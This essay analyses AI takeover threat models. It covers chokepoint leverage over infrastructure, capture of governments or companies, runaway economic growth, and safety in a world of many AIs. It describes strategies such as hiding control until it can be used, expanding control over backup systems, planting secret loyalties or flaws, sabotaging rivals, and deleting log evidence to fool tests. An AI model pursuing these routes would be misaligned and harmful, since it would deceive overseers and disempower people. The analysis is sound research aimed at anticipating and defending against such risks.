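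An AI could disempower humanity without being able to govern it. Destruction is enough if it kills everyone or leaves the survivors too few and too poor ever to recover. If many people survive, the AI only has to keep them from making important decisions. It could do that without giving them orders, by permanently denying them the energy, machines or weapons they would need to regain their influence.

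Denying people a system temporarily is a weaker threat. If losing the system would cost them *c* dollars a day and they would need *T* days to replace it, the threat is worth at most *c* × *T*. At $2 billion a day for 60 days, that is $120 billion. People would do better to refuse any demand that would harm them more than that loss, and a demand to give up their future surely would.

This limit disappears if people cannot survive the wait. If a country's food would run out in 30 days and restoring its transport would take 60, refusal would lead to deaths as well as financial losses, and its government might concede almost anything.

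Whoever controls a critical system may also be able to make it slower to replace. An AI that managed a power grid could ask to manage the backup system too, which might look like a sensible way to save money. If that raised the replacement time from 60 days to 300, the same threat would give the AI five times as much leverage. A government that looked ahead would refuse, but only if it recognised the request as a step towards a larger demand.

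### Five candidate systems

The systems that writers on AI worry about differ in how quickly people would feel their loss and how easy recovery would be. The times below are rough and assume that nobody is trying to stop the repairs.

| System | Who depends on it | Time to restore or replace it | Could people retake it physically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and chips | Most companies and governments, and AI itself | Hours or days to move work to a spare data centre, but years to build a chip factory | Yes, if they can enter the building or cut its power, but this is harder if the AI runs in many countries |
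| Electricity | Nearly everyone, through many separate grids | Hours or days if the equipment is intact, but a year or more for some large transformers | Usually, because crews can work much of the equipment by hand |
| Payments | Almost everyone who buys or sells | Days or weeks for a crude substitute, and years for a full one | They may not need to, if they can agree to keep other records |
| Communications | Most people, and the other four systems | Days or weeks to mend a cable, and much longer to replace many | Yes, and radio and satellites can carry some of the traffic |
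| Military command | Few people use it, but it can put everyone in danger | Hours or days for officers to set up another chain of command, unless weapons obey only the old one | Yes if the guards are human, but perhaps not if they are armed machines |

Electricity looks like the most dangerous of these to lose, since water pumps, hospitals and food stores all need it. But people can reach the physical parts of a grid. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand. They could not have done so if the utilities had got rid of the manual controls or the people who knew how to use them.

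Payment systems may be easier to replace than they look. In 1970 a dispute closed most of Ireland's banks for about six months. People kept trading by writing cheques that no bank could clear. Shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers and judged whose cheques were good. Strangers trading online would find this much harder.

Communications have narrow chokepoints. Farrell and Newman note that about 300 undersea cables carry 97 per cent of internet traffic between continents. In 2008 a ship's anchor severed two of them near Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia.

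Losing the supply of chips would hurt people more slowly, because their existing chips would keep working. It could still matter a great deal in a contest with AI, since people might need new chips to build systems that could oppose it. An AI that seized the military command system could keep people from using it only until they replaced it. But replacing it would do little to limit the destruction, because a nuclear war could be over before then.

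The five systems also depend on each other. Engineers need communications to restart a grid, and telephone exchanges need electricity. If the grid and the telephone network would each take three days to restore while the other was working, restoring both after they failed together could take much longer. An AI that controlled two systems might therefore have far more than twice the leverage of an AI that controlled one.

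Dependence can also protect people. Farrell and Newman cite the political scientist Joseph Nye's argument that states with entangled networks are less likely to attack each other because they would damage themselves. An AI running on the public grid would likewise harm itself by causing a general blackout, which would stop its own computers. Farrell and Newman reply that one side is often more dependent than the other. An AI could create such an imbalance by acquiring its own power stations and a stock of spare chips.

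Some important goods have no chokepoint. Farrell and Newman think the world oil market has no single point of control because there are so many sellers. If one seller refuses a buyer, the buyer can usually go to another.

### The abilities an AI would need

Like Sotala's desperate AIs, an AI that took control of such a system might need only a few strong abilities. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala calls the abilities needed for a takeover "crucial capabilities" and imagines an AI that has no others. That AI would be just as dangerous as a superintelligence.

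If control of a few critical systems is enough, an AI that excelled at hacking and persuasion could disempower humanity even if it were hopeless at everything else. This answers a common objection to worries about superintelligence, which is that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of.

Authority over a critical system can also make up for a lack of ability. Sotala points out that a person with ordinary human intelligence could start a third world war if they had authority over a nuclear power's arsenal. Similarly, an AI would not need to break into a power grid if the operator had already put it in charge. Operators might do this to save money, to keep up with competitors or because they trusted the system. They might even do it unintentionally. If an AI's advice had never been wrong, employees might be afraid of losing their jobs if they ignored it, and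 the AI would in practice be making the decisions.

Sotala's examples, such as hacking and biological warfare, might be enough to cause destruction or temporarily deny people access to something. Keeping a grid running for decades takes other skills, such as repairing equipment and obtaining spare parts. An AI that could seize a grid but not maintain it would still need human engineers, who could refuse to work or quietly undermine it. So lasting control requires more crucial capabilities than causing a disaster does, though still far fewer than all possible capabilities.

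### The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean

In the early sixteenth century, Portugal tried to control trade across the Indian Ocean by holding a few ports. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, uses the episode to show how a small force can gain power over much larger societies, though he warns that he is not a historian and that such cases prove nothing about AI. The campaign is still a useful test of the chokepoint argument because we can see what happened to the trade after the Portuguese took the ports.

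Afonso de Albuquerque became governor of Portugal's possessions in India in 1509. According to Madras Musings' *The Portuguese first on the Coromandel*, he believed that Portugal could protect its interests only by holding Malacca, Hormuz and the mouth of the Red Sea. Malacca lay on the main sea route between India and China, and Hormuz lay at the entrance to the Persian Gulf. Together, the three places covered the main trade routes into and out of the Indian Ocean.

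Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, but his ships carried heavy guns. He forced the ruler of Hormuz to submit in 1507, then lost his hold on it when some of his captains deserted. He seized Goa as a base in 1510, took Malacca the following year, and retook Hormuz in 1515. The Portuguese required merchant ships to buy passes and seized many that sailed without one. They also made ships call at their ports and pay customs duties.

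The plan failed at Aden, which guards the approach to the Red Sea. Albuquerque attacked the city in 1513, but the scaling ladders broke under his men's weight and he had to withdraw. Portuguese fleets could raid ships on the Red Sea route but could not close it.

Many Muslim traders also adapted by moving from Malacca to other ports, such as Aceh in Sumatra. Ships from Aceh later carried pepper towards the Red Sea outside Portuguese control. By about the middle of the century, large quantities of spices were again reaching Venice through Egypt, and some historians estimate that this trade was as large as before the Portuguese arrived.

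Portugal could therefore tax the Indian Ocean's trade profitably and block some of it, but it never governed the societies around the ocean. The great Asian states still ruled far more people than Portugal did. Portugal lost Hormuz to a Persian and English force in 1622 and Malacca to the Dutch in 1641. It kept Goa until 1961, more than three centuries after it could no longer control the ocean's trade from there.

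Farrell and Newman see similar reactions more recently. When the United States barred the Chinese company ZTE from buying American parts, China's government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. After Western politicians threatened in 2014 to cut Russia off from SWIFT, Russia looked for other ways to make payments. The more a state uses a hub as a weapon, the more reason others have to leave it. An AI that revealed its control of a system early would give people the same warning, so it would have reason to hide that control until it could use it effectively.

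The comparison understates an AI's power in one way and overstates it in another. Merchants in the Indian Ocean had decades to find new routes, and people didn't need pepper to survive, whereas a modern city without running water would have only days to find another supply. But the Portuguese could live in their forts and sail their own ships, while an AI that seized a power grid today would depend on human workers to keep it running.

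### What recent tests and failures show

AI systems are already very good at breaking into computer networks, a crucial capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on simulated networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest test so far, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Earlier tests contained a weakness for the model to find, but AISI did not deliberately plant one in this network.

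Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the test network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

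The network's computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them. Zorz (2026) lists further limits in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no real users, and the models had only one narrow goal. But AISI thought a larger budget or some human guidance could have improved the results.

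Active defenders can make a big difference, but organisations do not always use them well. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, describes an exercise in which an American government agency staged attacks on a water operator and a government body. The testers gained a foothold in both. The water operator's staff quickly isolated them, but the government body failed to act on its own security alerts.

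In another AISI test, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the country to face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement of November 2026. So far, the centre has seen criminals using AI become faster and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

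These results concern the ability to get into systems, while a run of outages in November 2026 offers some evidence about what happens when an important system stops. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and other organisations within a single week. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.

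The government and the companies that commented said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. (Hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.) Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. The National Security Agency lost an internal network after installing security updates, and the director of national intelligence said some of its systems had not come back up as expected. The updates came after AI helped find flaws in a widely used programming language.

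The outages show that a fault in one organisation can disrupt millions of people, which supports the claim about dependence. They are not examples of AI seizing a chokepoint, however, and they also show how soon such systems can recover when their owners still control them and nobody is trying to stop the repair. Recovery would be harder if an attacker tried to prolong the outage or attacked several systems at once.

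### When temporary leverage becomes lasting control

An AI will keep control of a system only if people can neither retake it nor learn to live without it. To stop them from retaking it, the AI would have to defend buildings whose locations people know, probably with armed machines or loyal human guards. It would also have to maintain the equipment without relying on workers who might turn against it.

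The AI would also have to prevent people from replacing the system. Losing some systems would itself make replacement hard, because people would struggle to build new power stations without electricity or to organise the job without communications. With other systems, the AI would have to find and stop each attempt, as the Portuguese failed to do with the pepper ships from Aceh. Control of communications would help, since an AI that could read people's messages might learn of a replacement before it was ready.

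An AI that controls a critical system might still win even if people could eventually replace that system, provided it used the time to build power stations, factories and weapons of its own. Suppose replacing the system takes 60 days and building these takes two years. The AI will probably lose its leverage first, unless it can force people to make concessions that give it more time. But if companies have already put the AI in charge of automated factories, it may have most of what it needs on the first day.

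AIs could disempower people without any one of them controlling the world. One AI might control a region's electricity while another controlled its communications, and each could cut people off from the system it controlled. But if two rival AIs could each supply electricity to the same people, neither could cut them off alone. An AI that took over a whole government or company might gain control of several of these systems at once, along with the legal authority to run them.

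People can reduce the leverage that a chokepoint gives by storing spare transformers, keeping manual controls and training crews to work without computers in advance. These measures cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so companies and governments always have a reason to cut them. An AI's potential leverage could therefore grow for years without the AI doing anything to increase it.

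## What follows if a misaligned AI captures one state or company

A misaligned AI that took over one country's government would disempower its people, but most of humanity lives elsewhere. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, and China about 17 per cent. If the AI took over a company, even fewer people would lose control directly. The owners would lose any real say in what the company did, but its staff and customers could leave, and the government could shut it down. Neither kind of capture would by itself disempower nearly all humans.

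### How an AI could take over from the inside

An AI could capture an institution without escaping from its computers or openly disobeying anyone. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* describes a scenario in which Google starts to follow its own AI's advice on strategy and new products. Officially, the AI only ever gives advice. The advice is good, and Google grows richer and more influential. By the time the AI nudges it into increasingly questionable actions, the company is too powerful for society to stop. Meanwhile, the AI has written code that people struggle to understand, and this code quietly sabotages other AI projects until Google dominates the world.

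A government could lose control in a similar way. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on companies' internal AI systems, distinguishes deliberate coups from unintentional seizures of power, in which a government comes to depend on a company's advanced AI for critical strategic operations. If that AI were misaligned, officials might keep signing orders long after they could no longer judge them.

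A coup would be quicker. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, examines how AI could help people stage one. Machines loyal to a single leader could replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused to take part. Developers could also give AI systems secret loyalties that tests fail to find, or keep for themselves the systems that are best at hacking, weapons design and planning. The plotters would not need a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

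The report is mainly about human plotters, but a misaligned AI could use many of the same methods. In one example, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI for strategic advice. Conspirators hack it and use it to tell all the officers at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The officers believe this, so hardly anyone resists. A misaligned AI in the same role could send that message without any conspirators.

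Davidson and his co-authors recommend that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI cannot affect all their equipment. This would help less if the suppliers built on the same base model.

### Whether a person or the AI is in charge

A human usurper might also use AI to take over a state. The AI Futures Project describes how the chief executive of OpenBrain, the leading company in the AI 2027 scenario, might do it. In the story, developers can give AIs the goals they want, but nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has. In August 2027, the chief executive tells a private, unmonitored copy of OpenBrain's AI to make the company's other systems secretly loyal to him. The government sets up a committee to oversee the company too late to stop him.

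In 2028 the government hands rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain to stay ahead of China. The rivals' chief executives are suspicious and have their own AIs inspect OpenBrain's AI, but it is stronger and fools their tests. OpenBrain's chief executive eventually runs the country from behind a figurehead president. Members of the project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator in a similar way at 2 to 20 per cent, assuming that AIs do not take over themselves.

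The project observes that from the outside, this would look almost the same as an AI using the chief executive and later turning on him. The chief executive could not easily tell the difference either, because he has no way to inspect the AI's goals. Forethought similarly argues that if the plotters of any coup rely on secretly misaligned AIs, the coup may succeed until the AIs take power from them. A human coup could even make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have removed the soldiers and officials who might have resisted the AIs.

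Audits for hidden goals could help against both an AI that secretly serves a particular person and one that serves itself. After a takeover, however, the difference between the two matters a great deal. A human ruler might have a change of heart or leave power to someone kinder. Foreign governments could also threaten the ruler's life, whereas an AI with copies in several places might be harder to threaten.

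### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A captured state might come to dominate the others by growing faster. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines this possibility for states in general. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, with output doubling about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same. But if AI and robots do nearly all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, and they in turn produce more output. Its growth rate could then rise as its economy gets bigger.

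A simple equation for this kind of growth is

dY/dt = 0.01Y²,

where *Y* is the size of the economy and *t* is time. An economy of size 2 starts out growing at 2 per cent per unit of time, and an economy of size 1 at only 1 per cent. If *Y*₀ is the starting size, then

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − 0.01Y₀t).

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Ratio if both grew exponentially at equal rates |
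|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 2 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 2 |

By time 40, a twofold lead has become sixfold. By time 49.5, the larger economy makes up 99 per cent of the total. At time 50 its size in the equation becomes infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can describe growth only until energy, materials or new ideas run short.

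Both economies follow the same curve, and the larger one is always 50 units of time ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also describes an economic lead as being further along a shared curve. As in the race between AI companies, the same lead in time becomes a bigger advantage once growth speeds up. Davidson gives the example of a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's. At 3 per cent growth, it is 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times larger.

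Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. Even if it does, other countries could keep up by trading with each other. Suppose a third economy, of size 1.5, joined the smaller one in the table to form a bloc that grew like a single economy of size 2.5. By time 39 the bloc would have reached 100, and the former leader only about 9. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would give the United States about 70 per cent of world output.

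No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on factories and machines in many countries, so a leading country that stopped trading might see its output fall sharply. Davidson thinks it might accept this, because if its economy could double every year or even every week, it would soon make up the loss.

Davidson gives more weight to the spread of technology as an obstacle. Copying an invention is easier than making it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. If an American AI showed German factory workers how to build better robots, those robots would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

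Davidson suggests that this effort might come from an alliance trying to leave authoritarian countries behind, or from a small group that had seized power in the leading country. A misaligned AI in control of a government would be in a similar position to that group. It could ban profitable exports even if companies and voters objected, and if its copies shared one goal, they would be unlikely to break away and compete with each other. A captured state is therefore better placed than an ordinary one to outgrow the rest of the world, though suddenly halting exports might alert other governments.

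### Whether others could copy fast enough

Kokotajlo argued in the discussion of Davidson's essay that copying would be too slow to matter. If AI sped up one country's progress a hundredfold, engineers elsewhere would still need about as long as before to reverse-engineer a new product, and it would be obsolete by the time they succeeded. Spying would also become harder, because AIs would do the secret work, leaving few people to bribe.

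Davidson replied that other countries would have AIs to help with the copying. Kokotajlo answered that those AIs might be six months behind the best. If progress were a hundred times faster than normal, six months would bring 50 years of normal progress, and a country with weapons from 50 years in the future would have an enormous military advantage. Davidson accepted that such a gap might make copying too slow, but expected other countries to catch up once the leader ran out of ways to improve its AI software. They might then still have years to build robots and factories.

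They also disagreed about how much the leader would need from established companies. ASML, a Dutch company, is almost alone in making the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson thought ASML could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and work with the second-best AI company instead. Kokotajlo thought superintelligent AIs would get around a refusal, for example by buying the company, stealing its data or hiring away its staff. He thought they could also slow down the leader's rivals, so that no second-best AI became good enough to offer an alternative. Davidson considered this point Kokotajlo's strongest.

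Their disagreement is partly about the speed of progress, which nobody can yet measure. But sabotaging rival projects before they caught up would be an obvious step for a misaligned AI, as it is in Sotala's story about Google.

Davidson thinks it is possible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world too. The world has roughly $400 trillion worth of factories, machines and other productive equipment. A company that started with $1 trillion worth would have to double it nine times, to $512 trillion, to overtake the rest of the world. To do that within a nine-month lead in AI, it would have to double its equipment every month. Davidson initially estimated that equipment would double about once a year soon after AI could match human workers. At that rate, nine doublings would take about nine years.

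In the discussion, Davidson accepted that the count should start later, when AI had finished improving rapidly and could design better robots. This made the outcome more plausible, but Davidson would still bet against it. Companies are easier to coordinate than countries, which would help a captured company keep its technology secret. But a government would have strong reasons to intervene before the company's factories could equip an army, so the AI might have to capture the government as well.

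### Growing while others hold back

Davidson deliberately leaves war out of his argument. Kokotajlo also assumes in his replies that other countries don't attack the leader or cut off its trade. A captured state would therefore have to keep other countries from intervening until it was strong enough to resist them.

Other governments might well want to intervene. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states in that position to consider sabotage and physical attacks. Miles Brundage warns in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even a huge gap in growth rates could lead a country to strike first,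 and that it might have only weeks or months to decide.

There are also reasons to expect foreign governments to hesitate. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's AI programme. Bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. If the capture were secret, foreign governments would have even less reason to act, because the same leaders would still appear to be in charge.

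An AI that captured a nuclear state would also gain the protection of its weapons, but those weapons would not let it rule other nuclear states. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued that trying to dominate a nuclear rival would remain a gamble even with a first strike that was 95 per cent effective. Against 400 warheads, such a strike would leave 20.

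Better technology might change this. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could allow one country to disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. The leading country might find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stopped every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, replies that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. Davidson thought an economy doubling every month would probably overcome them eventually.

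A misaligned AI might not care how many people a nuclear attack killed, but it would care about losing its data centres, power stations and factories. The threat of retaliation would therefore deter it as long as it needed equipment that missiles could reach. If it moved enough of its industry into space or deep underground, the threat would deter it much less.

### Spreading to other governments

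The AI might not have to outgrow or defeat other states if it could capture them too. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments and offer to help them dominate the world. Governments with little to lose would be most likely to accept, as several do when Agent-4 offers its services in the 2026 scenario.

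An AI that controlled a company with customers abroad would have a simpler way to gain influence over other governments. Their ministries and armies might already use the company's products and could come to depend on them, as the first government did. In the AI Futures Project's story, OpenBrain's AI designs software for American autonomous weapons and hides flaws in it that the Pentagon fails to notice. If the company sold such software abroad, its AI could hide flaws in the weapons of many armies at once.

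Each new government would add to the AI's resources and leave fewer states able to oppose it, but it would also increase the risk of discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that each government has an independent 10 per cent chance of discovering the AI's real goals and warning the others. The chance that none does so is about 35 per cent with ten governments and 12 per cent with twenty. Large powers would also have good reason to keep a rival's AI out of their armed forces, even if they didn't suspect it was misaligned.

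### A single ruler or a divided world

If the AI disarmed the remaining nuclear powers or captured their governments, it could prevent any challenge to its rule and would become a singleton. The capture of one state would then be an early stage of the familiar scenario in which one AI rules the world.

Growth alone might instead leave the AI's territory producing, say, 99 per cent of the world's output, while the humans outside it still have enough nuclear weapons to deter the AI from attacking. The AI couldn't remove every threat to itself, so it would not be a singleton. People outside its territory would still govern themselves, but they would have little influence over how civilisation develops. As in Bales's borderline case, it is debatable whether this counts as disempowerment.

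If the two sides were more evenly matched, they might divide the world between them. In the story about OpenBrain's chief executive, China's weaker superintelligence is still strong enough to bargain, and the two sides split Earth and space into spheres of influence. If a misaligned AI had been in the chief executive's place, and China's leaders had kept control of their own AI, the misaligned AI would have ruled only part of the world. The Chinese government would have kept power in its own sphere, though ordinary Chinese people might have had no more say than before.

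Expansion into space could make such a division permanent. According to Forethought's essay, less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If nobody expanded into space, the leader would eventually run out of technologies to discover, and the others would catch up. But if the leader claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it had 90 per cent of world output, it could keep that share after losing its technological lead. A state with 60 per cent of output might get only 60 per cent of the resources, unless the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

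For a partition to last, the human side would also have to keep the AI out of its government and industry, including any machines and software it bought from the other side. The human side would probably need powerful AI of its own to do this and to avoid falling behind. If that AI were misaligned too, the world would still be divided, but humans might not control either part.

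## The case that many rival AIs keep humans safe

Another powerful AI could threaten humanity, but it might also help protect it. If power is divided among many AIs and some are loyal to people, the loyal ones might hold off the others, and humanity's safety would not depend entirely on the goals of one system.

### One gamble or many

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world of many superintelligent AIs because there may be enough aligned ones to protect people even if most are not aligned. The AIs they have in mind seek power, plan strategically and can improve themselves.

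People might also gain influence by choosing sides, as small states do when they join alliances. Suppose one AI controls 45 per cent of the world's military and industrial strength, a rival AI controls 40 per cent, and humans control the other 15. Neither AI has a majority, but either would gain one with human help, so each has a reason to offer people good terms. People lose this influence if one AI grows past 50 per cent or if the two AIs join forces.

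### How many aligned AIs people would need

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each new AI a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. They don't say how many aligned AIs would be enough, and the answer matters a great deal. Suppose there are ten AIs, and whether one is aligned has no bearing on the rest. The chance that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%,

and the chance that at least two are is

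1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10(0.1)(0.9⁹) ≈ 26%.

The table also shows what happens if alignment is easier and each AI has a 30 per cent chance.

| Situation | Chance of safety at 10% each | Chance of safety at 30% each |
|---|---|---|
| One AI rules alone | 10% | 30% |
| Ten AIs, and people need one aligned | 65% | 97% |
| Ten AIs, and people need two | 26% | 85% |
| Ten AIs, and people need three | 7% | 62% |
| Ten AIs, and people need four | 1.3% | 35% |
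| Ten AIs, and people need five | 0.2% | 15% |
| Ten AIs that are all aligned or all misaligned | 10% | 30% |

If each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, ten AIs are much safer than one when a single aligned AI can protect people, and they remain safer than one when it takes two. If it takes three, people would be safer with one AI. If each AI has a 30 per cent chance, ten are safer than one as long as protecting people takes no more than four aligned AIs.

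The last row shows the chances if either all the AIs are aligned or none are, perhaps because every company uses the same training method. Ten AIs are then no safer than one. But if people need three aligned AIs, this is slightly better than independence (10 per cent against 7), because ten independent AIs would rarely include three aligned ones.

In the comments on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the alignment researcher Abram Demski doubts that the AIs would be independent even with hundreds or thousands of leading companies, because the companies would all use similar methods and data. The strong correlation between current models' errors supports his doubt, although it is weaker evidence about their goals.

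The number of aligned AIs that people need might also grow with the total number of AIs. If there are a hundred independent AIs and each has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, about ten will be aligned. If people need 5 per cent of the AIs to be aligned, their chance of safety is about 98 per cent. If they need 20 per cent, it is about 0.2 per cent. With a large population, people are almost sure to be safe if the expected aligned share is comfortably larger than the share they need, and almost sure not to be if it is much smaller.

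### How aligned and misaligned AIs would fare against each other

The number of guards people need depends on how well an aligned AI can fight a misaligned one. The AI Futures Project's commentary on its 2026 scenario lists advantages for each side.

An aligned AI has the advantage that it can tell the truth about itself. In the scenario, this is just enough for the loyal Elara-3 to prevail over the misaligned Agent-4, which is more intelligent. The American president orders the two AIs to test each other, and within a week they carry out hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, and it points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's record. The experts find the results ambiguous, but they judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president has it shut down.

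An aligned AI can also expect human support if people work out which AIs to trust. In one scenario, the loyal AI Elara-3 is behind its rivals until the government transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to the company that made Elara-3. Competition between companies had made it more likely that at least one of them would build a loyal AI. But Elara-3 took the lead only after the government had put most of the country's AI resources in one place, which complicates using the scenario to argue for spreading power out.

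A misaligned AI has more freedom to act than an aligned one. Developers will probably train an aligned AI to obey the law and to ask people before doing anything important, which takes time and rules out some plans altogether. For example, the misaligned Agent-4 helps criminal gangs so that governments will want its help in fighting crime. The aligned Elara-3 would not consider doing this, or would ask for permission first.

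A misaligned AI can also choose where to attack. Some domains may be offence-dominant, meaning that causing harm is easier than preventing it. If biology is one of them, having AIs that can protect computer networks doesn't help people much.

Suppose one of ten AIs is aligned and can stop 90 per cent of attacks. If each of the other nine attacks once, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent. In the extreme case, any misaligned AI could kill everyone whatever the others did, so people would need all ten to be aligned. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. A single AI would be far safer, even with a 90 per cent chance of being misaligned.

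### Whether a world of many AIs would last

Rival AIs can protect people only if the leading AI doesn't eliminate the others first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three lengths of time. *L* is the leader's head start over the next AI, *A* is the time the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack, and *D* is the time the other AI needs to prepare a defence. The defence is ready at time *L* + *D*, so the leader wins if

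A < L + D.

In one example, *A* (the time the attack takes) is 100, *D* (the time the defence takes) is 50 and *L* (the attacker's head start) is 51. If these are days, the attack comes on day 100, one day before the defence is ready. Suppose instead that both AIs have less computing power, so that attack and defence each take 50 per cent longer, while the head start stays the same. The defence is then ready on day 126, before the attack comes on day 150, and both AIs survive.

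Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacking will take less time than defending, and less time than the second AI needs to catch up. Either condition is enough for the leading AI to win. They therefore conclude that people should want a world of many AIs, although a single winner may be more likely unless someone acts to prevent it.

They suggest that developers could find and repair security flaws before releasing an AI, which would give its defence a head start. Developers could also build AIs with different weaknesses, so that no single method of attack would work against all of them. Keeping AIs unsure of who is ahead might help too, because an AI that attacks when it is behind may leave itself undefended against a rival that strikes first.

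The model covers only attacks by AIs on other AIs, and it assumes the AIs can't settle their differences by bargaining. It also treats a successful defence as final, which would be too optimistic if attackers kept finding new methods.

### Defences that protect everyone

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people could also make the world much harder to attack. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Medicine in the scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin asks why people with such technology would still be helpless against a virus in 2030.

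Better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light might reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four. Sensors that told people within hours that they had caught it might reduce it by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, the total reduction is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing that number by 18 brings it to one or fewer, so an outbreak would usually die out. Buterin gives these figures as rough guesses, and they don't cover other threats in the scenario, such as mosquito-sized killer drones.

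Even an imperfect defence can be useful. An AI that already has a lot of power might not risk an attack that would probably leave many people alive and aware of what it had done. A desperate AI would be harder to deter, because it may attack even when the odds are poor.

The plan depends on three conditions. Local authorities or their own AIs must run the defences, so that the attacker doesn't already control them. The attacker must be unable to hack all the defences at once. And people must still want to defend themselves, even if a very persuasive AI tells them there is no danger.

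Buterin expects defenders to beat hackers in the end. An AI that finds flaws helps attackers at first, but a developer can run the same AI on a program before releasing it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research that partly supports this. If attacker and defender can each find only one flaw, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker will get in, but if both can find nearly all the flaws, the defender can repair them first.

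Good design can also limit the damage when an attacker gets in. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which lets each component use only what its task requires. Mathematical proofs show that seL4 keeps the components separate, so breaking into one does not give access to the others. Most organisations fall far short of this standard, and AI models can already break into hardened networks that nobody is actively defending.

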